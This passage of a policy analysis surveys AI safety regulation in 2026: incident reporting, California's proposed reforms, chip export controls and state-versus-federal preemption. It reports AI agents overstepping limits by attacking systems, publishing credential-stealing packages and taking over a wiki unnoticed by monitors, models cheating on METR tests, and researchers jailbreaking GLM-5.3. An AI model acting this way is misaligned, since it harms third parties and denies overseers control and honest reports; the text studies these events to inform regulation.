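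HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU data protection law, a personal data breach depends on a failure of security, whoever or whatever caused it. The main duty to notify falls on the organisation that holds the data, regardless of training compute, whether a model is on the market or whether the developer was paying attention. The duty applies only if personal data are involved, and in July KQED reported that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. A regulator would also learn very little about the model from a notification. As a backup, though, data protection law resembles the poor but independent check in the first table.

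### The incident that OpenAI did not report

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report the incident to the European AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers may be part of the reason.

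OpenAI therefore reported one attack by its agents under the Act but not another. The two incidents differ in seriousness and perhaps in which models were involved, so OpenAI may have had a defensible legal reason. But if the text allows either choice, the developer in effect decides what the regulator hears. If OpenAI knew about the RubyGems incident in time, a report in May might also have led officials to ask, before the larger attack in July, how the company contained its agents.

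OpenAI did file a European report on another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. These cases are known because somebody eventually found them, so we can't tell from them how many incidents remain unreported.

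LawAI proposes a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which would protect developers from sanctions over incidents they report. The code of practice already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Stronger protection would reduce the conflict between reporting and liability, but victims might object if it also blocked their claims. A legislature would therefore have to limit the protection to regulatory penalties.

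### California's attempt to widen the definition

Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The agency also had to consider independent verifiers inside developers' offices, independent checks of their safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch two years earlier.

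On-site verifiers could notice incidents that a developer had missed or preferred to ignore, which would make them a more independent safeguard than another reporting law. But they will take time, since the order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 just for publishing the criteria that such organisations must meet. The order also refers to "large frontier developers", a category that still depends on having trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

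LawAI published detailed amendments in response to the order. Its first priority is to make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and the theft of unreleased weights. A developer can observe these events, so it would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. A duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for such events.

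Other amendments address the shared compute threshold. Frontier developers would have to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models, regardless of training compute, including internal models and those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, without new legislation. It could also compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

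These changes would probably have covered both the July attack and RubyGems. They would not remove the threshold completely, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A newcomer that reached dangerous capabilities with less compute would still not have to report to California. The state would need another trigger, such as spending or a capability test, to cover that case.

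A wider definition could also produce more reports than officials can use. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If each such attempt counts as circumventing a control, a large developer might have many to report every week, and officials could miss a serious one. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine reports and submit less urgent ones periodically, reserving rapid notice for the most severe events. Ziosi likewise lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make. The risk of too many reports is a better reason to sort them by urgency than to keep a definition that may have excluded the July attack.

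The administration's recommendations, published on 18 November, include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, those standards would not depend on a compute threshold, but a bill would still have to define which companies they covered.

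None of this was law in early December. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that on 1 December Newsom promised another executive order so that agencies could prepare before any bill passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants "full incident reporting" in law. Becerra would probably be the one to decide whether to call a special legislative session.

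Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and it cannot change any definition itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final bill replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power with these recommendations, so even an outdated threshold stays in force until the Legislature changes it.

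## Export controls alongside domestic safety rules

Improving California's definition of a frontier model would do little about a company that trains a model in Beijing and puts its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, online. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Export controls are the main American policy tool aimed at such companies. They limit the chips a developer can get but do not require it to test anything, so they affect domestic safety rules only indirectly.

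### Which chips, for whom and on what terms

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

The table gives the main terms as of December 2026. The first three rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, and the last two from the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November.

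| Who gets the chips | Terms |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, for chips up to about the H200's level | Export licence; officials decide case by case if the exporter meets set conditions |
| Buyers in China, for faster chips | Export licence; officials presume refusal |
| Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries | Export licence; officials presume refusal |
| Data centres anywhere that rent "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Export licence; officials decide case by case |
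| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Export licence, except for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale |

An exporter that wants to sell H200 chips to China must show that American customers will not have to wait longer as a result. Its shipments to China can't exceed half of what it sells in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses them remotely.

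Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the cut-off for "significant" computing power at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get an export licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

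US export policy has changed direction several times since January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended chip controls worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it last month. It stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. A September 2025 rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies lasted about six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. Before January 2026, officials worked from a presumption that they would refuse export licences for the H200.

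### What a lead gives regulators

Testing a model before release takes time, and a government may be more willing to require it if no foreign rival is about to release something similar. A three-month approval process uses up half of a six-month lead over rivals and all of a three-month lead.

One company used such a lead for safety in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the episode shows that a lead of a few months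 can be useful. It does not show that export controls created the lead, and a company could equally use one to train its next model.

There is good evidence that China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. They attribute part of the gap to controls on the machines that make the densest chips. It is much harder to determine how much having less computing power delays a country's models.

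### What chip sales can reveal and require

Chip sales are concentrated enough that a large purchase may be the first visible sign of a large training run. The November rule adds to this visibility by requiring data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers.

The rule also covers much smaller projects than the safety laws do. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about one year to reach Europe's 10²⁵. They could train DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, in about four months. A data centre that follows the rule would therefore identify Chinese customers long before they crossed either threshold. But the information would go to export officials, and the rule does not cover American companies that train at home, the main targets of domestic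 safety laws.

Outsiders have to rely on other evidence about AI development in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a large site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. At the same 40 percent utilization, 81,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The images can show that a training run of this size is possible, but not whether anyone is carrying one out or what precautions they are taking.

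Export controls can also make it harder to track who buys AI chips, because a Chinese company that switches to Huawei no longer appears in Nvidia's sales records. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where export licences exist.

The government can also attach conditions to a sale. *Export license exception expanded* describes a programme that lets foreign data centres receive chips without a separate export licence for each shipment if they meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, went further. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it offered advanced chips and models to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures.

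The conditions in this year's rules concern supply, chip performance and who may use the chips. None requires a developer to test its models for dangerous behaviour, although future conditions could. For example, BIS could let a data centre in Malaysia receive chips only if every customer training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP published and followed a safety framework, as California requires. As with a voluntary safe harbour, buyers will accept such terms only while the benefit of the chips outweighs the burden of complying.

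### Whether scarcity made models more efficient

If scarce chips did push DeepSeek towards efficient training, the controls helped V3 stay below the compute thresholds. The company's statements support part of this argument. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Its engineers have written that they trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the first controls. They designed parts of the model around the H800's slower connections to other chips.

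However, slower connections give developers a reason to send less data between chips, which keeps the chips busier but doesn't reduce the number of operations that a legal threshold counts. V3's count is low mainly because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. A conventional model of the same size, trained on the same text, would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the European threshold, though it would probably also have been more capable. Google published large mixture-of-experts models in 2021, and the French company Mistral released one in 2023. Export controls restricted neither company's chips, so developers didn't need a chip shortage to come up with the design, though the shortage may have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to use it.

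The evidence from later Chinese developers is also mixed. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, credits changes in architecture for Kimi K3's performance. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If they are right, some of the efficiency came from copying. 佘 replies that Moonshot improved its next model, K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against copying, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and could have collected answers earlier. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the improvement also involved substantially more computation for reinforcement learning, so it is hardly a sign of greater efficiency.

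Developers everywhere are becoming more efficient, so export controls weaken compute thresholds only if they speed this up. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every 12 months without controls and every 10 months with them. A tenfold fall then takes 33 months instead of 40, so a threshold becomes outdated seven months earlier. A legislature could deal with this by reviewing the threshold more often. The controls would affect domestic rules mostly through published research, since a small American company can copy DeepSeek's methods and stay below 10²⁶ FLOP.

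### Rival chips and international agreement

A government that withholds chips may have less influence later, because its customers have a reason to build or buy alternatives. China is trying to do so, and Hart describes a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 and a reported DeepSeek plan to deploy 160,000 Huawei chips. But China's policy of making its own chips began years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot explain all of this investment.

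Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Export controls on chips give Huawei more customers, while controls on manufacturing equipment limit what it can make for them. Huawei also has little to offer other countries for now, judging by the headline of Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. So the United States can probably still attach conditions to chip sales to third countries for several years. It has less influence over Chinese companies, which already have a domestic supplier.

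Export controls may also make governments less willing to agree on shared safety rules. The November rule threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which may include countries whose cooperation a safety agreement would need. Nobody has measured how much this matters. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet Union for decades during the Cold War, and the two sides still signed several arms control treaties. In November 2024, two years after the first chip controls, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments can also offer to relax controls in negotiations. Washington suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates as part of a truce in which China relaxed its own limits on rare earth exports.

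Some Chinese developers have taken precautions without any agreement. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had done so, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing the model's weights.

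### When licensing moves projects abroad

Strict licensing at home can lead developers to train elsewhere, and export controls may reduce this. Suppose licensing prevents 10 risky projects at home, each of which would have caused 1 unit of expected harm. Without export controls, 4 of them reappear abroad, but with controls only 1 does, because the other 3 cannot get enough chips. The table shows the total reduction in harm for different levels of danger abroad.

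| Danger of a project abroad, compared with the same project at home | Licensing alone | Licensing with export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 9.5 |
| The same | 6 | 9 |
| 2.5 times | 0 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | −6 | 6 |
| 10 times | −30 | 0 |

Licensing alone does more harm than good if a project abroad is more than 2.5 times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody there inspects it. With export controls added, the threshold rises to 10 times. Export controls have no effect on their own in this example, since no project would move without licensing. The interaction is therefore three times the relative danger, or +12 when projects abroad are four times as dangerous.

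The example assumes that all the projects that would move abroad are equally dangerous. In practice, export controls are most likely to stop projects that need many chips, and the one that still moves may be the most dangerous. If the four projects together would cause 4 units of harm and the remaining one accounts for 3 of these, the controls prevent only 1 unit.

The present controls would also do little to stop an American developer from moving abroad. Exports to most allied countries, including Britain and Japan, need no licence, and the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with American headquarters. Unless Congress or BIS changed the rules, the 1 in the example would therefore be closer to 4.

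A simpler way to limit relocation is to attach the duty to something a company cannot relocate. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, a company that trained a model in Norway would still need approval to release it in the United States. The permits that Sanders and Casar propose for work on advanced AI would be easier to avoid if they covered only work done in the United States.

No American licensing regime for frontier models is in force yet, so the best evidence on whether developers relocate comes from export controls on chips. Before the November rule, many Chinese developers rented computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Since the rule, customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion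 of cloud business, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models abroad. Companies evidently change where they use computing power when rules change, although these were looking for chips and not for weaker safety laws.

Users can move more easily than training runs, and no chip control prevents them from downloading a model that refuses less.

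### Smuggled chips, rented chips and downloaded weights

Licensing and export controls share some weaknesses, so neither is a reliable backup for the other. Smuggled chips evade export controls, and a project that uses them is unlikely to apply for a training licence. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including server and cooling. By comparison, Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, if each of its 1.5 million chips does half the work of an H100. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

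The November rule closes much, but not all, of the gap for rented chips. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in all of them. Training one model across these sites would be slow, but the customer could easily run many copies of a finished model on them. The exemption for recommender systems also requires a data centre to know what its customer is computing.

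Neither an export control nor a withdrawn licence can recall weights that a developer has already published, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, and describe the model as having no meaningful safeguards. Z.ai, the developer, says that it trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and that it screens risky requests and monitors the model's work. Screening and monitoring can protect a service that Z.ai runs itself, but someone who runs the model on their own computers can omit both.

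Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run, which matters for very large operations but much less for small ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Both sides in the debate over export controls can cite the gap between the best Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones, because it is small but still exists. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone.

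| Open-weight model | Developer | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the method and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. 佘 claims in a commentary that its predecessor, K3, had cut the gap from more than a year to about four months, but by Raschka's measure DeepSeek-R1 was already only 130 days behind in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. Mantell and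 Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. Closed developers may also have better unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show what the controls achieved. A three-month gap could mean that the controls added two months to a gap that would otherwise have been one month, that they added nothing, or that a Chinese company would have been ahead without them. Other factors matter a lot, since Amazon faces no export controls and its model Ergo is still nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese figures also reflect leaky controls, because developers had access to smuggled and rented chips as well as their own. Finally, a benchmark measures how well one copy of a model works, but a chip shortage may have more effect on how many copies a company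 can run.

The November rule may allow a better test because it should affect Chinese developers that rented chips abroad much more than those that owned enough. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups' models improve during 2027, but they would need to know how much each developer had rented. BIS may learn this from export licence applications, but outsiders can only estimate it. Any chips that developers bought before the rule took effect would delay the result.

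## State, federal and international rules on the same developer

Export controls are federal, but most of the binding safety duties on American frontier developers come from state laws and the European Union. One company may therefore face a strict rule in one place and a weaker rule, or none, in another. Economists have studied this arrangement in the car industry, where a strict state rule can achieve much less than it seems to when a weaker federal rule also applies.

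### Clean cars in one state, dirty cars in another

By 2009, fourteen US states had pledged to limit the greenhouse gases that new cars emit per mile. A federal standard already required each carmaker's new cars to meet an average fuel economy target across the country. A carmaker that sold cleaner cars in those states could therefore sell dirtier ones elsewhere and still comply with the federal standard.

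Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars, 40 of them in strict states, and the federal standard limits its fleet to an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. At first every car emits 250 grams. The strict states then set a limit of 220, which saves 40 × 30 = 1,200 grams when every car drives a mile. The carmaker can now let its other 60 cars emit 270 grams each, which adds 60 × 20 = 1,200 grams and leaves total emissions unchanged.

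Only a carmaker constrained by the federal average has a reason to offset cleaner sales in strict states with dirtier sales elsewhere. A carmaker that already beats the average could have sold dirtier cars anyway, so the industry as a whole should offset only part of the reduction. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) simulated the car market over several years and estimated that leakage would offset 70 to 80 percent of the emissions reduction from new cars in the strict states.

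The journal version, published under the same title (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem 2012), includes higher emissions from used cars as well as from new cars in other states. Counting these effects roughly doubles the cost per ton avoided. If the total cost stays the same, about half of the apparent reduction disappears. These figures come from a model, not from sales records.

Goulder and Stavins (2011) argue more generally that the interaction between state and federal policies depends on which covers more sources and which is stricter for the sources both cover. The form of the federal rule also matters. If it had set a minimum standard for every car instead of an average, selling cleaner cars in California would not have let automakers sell dirtier ones in Texas.

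### One model for every market

AI safety laws set minimum duties, so a developer can't make up for falling short in one state by taking extra care in another. Developers also usually release the same model everywhere. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that they cannot afford 50 different training runs, each of which may take several months.

If government *i* requires a level of care sᵢ and the developer makes only one product, the product gets

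care = max{s₁, s₂, …, sₙ}

If three rules require care levels of 40, 60 and 70, the developer operates at level 70 everywhere. Repealing the weakest rule does not change that level. Repealing the strictest lowers it to 60, rather than to whatever level the company would have chosen without any rules, so the weaker laws are useful as backups.

A strict rule in one jurisdiction does not always benefit people elsewhere. A developer can withhold a product from a strict market if it can do without that market. It can also use the same model everywhere but vary the filters and identity checks by jurisdiction, which costs far less than another training run. Rules about training and internal testing are therefore the most likely to benefit people elsewhere.

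Supporters and opponents of state AI laws both rely on this fact. Supporters say it lets one state protect people in all 50. The essay objects that people in other states bear the burden of rules they had no say in. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House similarly wants to stop states from regulating AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

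CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which covers the period to June, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that requires what most developers already do mainly affects those that don't, and it prevents the rest from quietly dropping the practice.

### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and New York's amended RAISE Act as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The three laws cover almost exactly the same companies and reserve the heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists the main differences.

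| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Regular filings on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
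| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Some | None stated |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) is the source for the deadlines, penalties and filing duties. In all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, and victims cannot sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

The safety framework requirements in California, New York and Illinois duplicate one another. One document on a company's website could probably satisfy all three, so the second and third laws add little work and little protection while the first is in force. Incident reports overlap almost as much. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours will already have gathered most of the information California requires within 15 days. But the reports go to different officials. In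 Illinois they go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The audit is the largest real difference. Illinois will require developers to publish audit results, so Californians will also be able to read them, and if a company fixes a weakness in response, it will probably fix it for everyone. However, in *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI researcher Bullock (2026) doubts that the audits will work well, because developers choose and pay their auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat once did, and Illinois officials have no explicit power to set stricter terms. The law mainly asks for competent auditors and "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

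Illinois has also applied preemption within its own borders. Its law prevents cities and counties from regulating AI.

State penalties are small compared with European ones for a company that also sells in Europe. The EU's AI Act lets European officials fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. Where European and state duties overlap, the threat of a European fine probably does more to make the company comply. State laws matter more when the EU has no similar requirement or European officials decide not to act.

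### What an equivalence clause switches off

All three state laws leave room for a future federal rule through an equivalence clause, a provision that lets compliance with another government's rule count as compliance with this one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how the clauses work:

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or piece of guidance that is "substantially equivalent" to the state's requirements, or stricter.
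2. A developer that wants to rely on it files a declaration with the state.
3. The developer then follows the federal requirements instead of the corresponding state ones.
4. If it breaks the federal requirements, it also violates state law.

California and New York apply this only to incident reports, so developers would still have to publish a safety framework under those states' laws, whatever Congress required. Illinois also applies it to frameworks and audits.

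Small differences could decide whether a federal rule counts as equivalent to a state's. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would give developers 15 days to report most incidents. California could easily accept that deadline, but New York and Illinois could reasonably decide that it is not equivalent to 72 hours. The draft also leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which all three states count in some circumstances, but it covers some dangerous events that cause no harm. An official would have to decide whether a rule that is narrower in one respect and broader in another is equivalent overall.

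Under an equivalence clause, a state keeps its own rule until a federal rule is at least roughly as strong. Through preemption, Congress can displace a state rule even if the federal replacement is weaker. If a new federal reporting duty is stronger than the state's, developers must meet it in both cases, but under an equivalence clause the state can still punish a company that breaks it.

Under this arrangement, Illinois might recognise a federal rule that California rejects, so developers would not necessarily get a single standard. State officials could also recognise a rule that looks strong but fails in practice. And the clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to the European AI Office doesn't count in California.

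### Exchanging state laws for federal audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment, and to repeat the process every six months. In return, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" in a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

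This is much narrower than the proposal that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That proposal began as a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation and offered almost nothing to replace that regulation.

Bullock considers the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed, but concludes that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good because it would remove so much state law. Bullock would call the exchange very reasonable if the draft displaced only the three frontier laws. But it could displace others, because courts have usually considered what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on the sale of certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states were not allowed to do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state chatbot law for children if companies could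 comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock also expects the draft to override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

The bar might have done the most harm by blocking laws that states have yet to pass. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI legislation, and the bar would have covered the three years in which models may change most. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum.

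A simple calculation shows what the federal rule has to achieve. Let the state laws remove S units of risk a year, let the bar last T years, and suppose the federal duties start after d years and have a probability p of working. Over the life of the bar, the exchange breaks even when the federal rule removes

F = S·T / (p·(T − d))

units a year. The table uses invented figures, with S = 30, T = 3 and d = 1.

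| Assumption | Risk the federal rule must remove each year |
|---|---|
| State laws stay the same; the federal rule is certain to work | 45 |
| State laws stay the same; 70% chance that the federal rule works | 64 |
| State laws would rise to 40 after the first year; the federal rule is certain to work | 55 |
| State laws would rise to 40 after the first year; 70% chance that the federal rule works | 79 |

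The exchange looks better over a longer period, because the federal framework would remain after the bar expired. In the first row, the states lose 90 units of protection in three years. If the federal rule then adds to the state laws for seven more years, it needs to remove only 10 units of risk a year to make up for that loss by the end of year ten. The calculation assumes that Congress lets the bar expire. It also counts a unit of risk in year two the same as one in year nine, which is hard to defend if the next few years are the most dangerous.

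The state laws are also largely unproven as an alternative. The Illinois audits have not begun, and officials in New York and Illinois have had little or no time to enforce their laws. Bullock notes that even in California, xAI complies with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A federal agency could set a minimum quality for these documents. A weakness on the federal side, according to Bullock's draft evaluation, is that it is unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the auditor's advice.

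### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to the exchange that Bullock would accept. It would bar states from imposing duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate companies that only use AI. So even if the bill passed, California could probably bring a case like its suit against OpenAI, which relies on the state's general business and nuisance laws.

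The July text has two drawbacks compared with the June draft. Its bar on state rules has no end date, and it would start immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. For up to a year, a developer might have no enforceable duty to maintain a framework. Congress could easily prevent this by starting the bar on the day the federal duties apply. The bar covers only state rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide whether that phrase exempts laws already in force.

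The FRONTIER Act would also displace some federal powers. On 12 June, the Trump administration used export control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock reports that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The government could not use any other federal law for this purpose unless that law referred to the new power. Developers would get a hearing and clear criteria, but the government could no longer improvise if the new procedure proved too slow.

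None of these proposals had become law by early December. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues found that the revised version would not preempt stronger state laws. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate safety bill, and considered that bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response published for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it unified the rules by preempting state laws. Cantwell's views will matter more from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and she may chair the committee.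 In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to persist but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has taken a voluntary approach in the meantime. On 29 September it announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the administration's task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December,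 and the deadlines for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards are in January.

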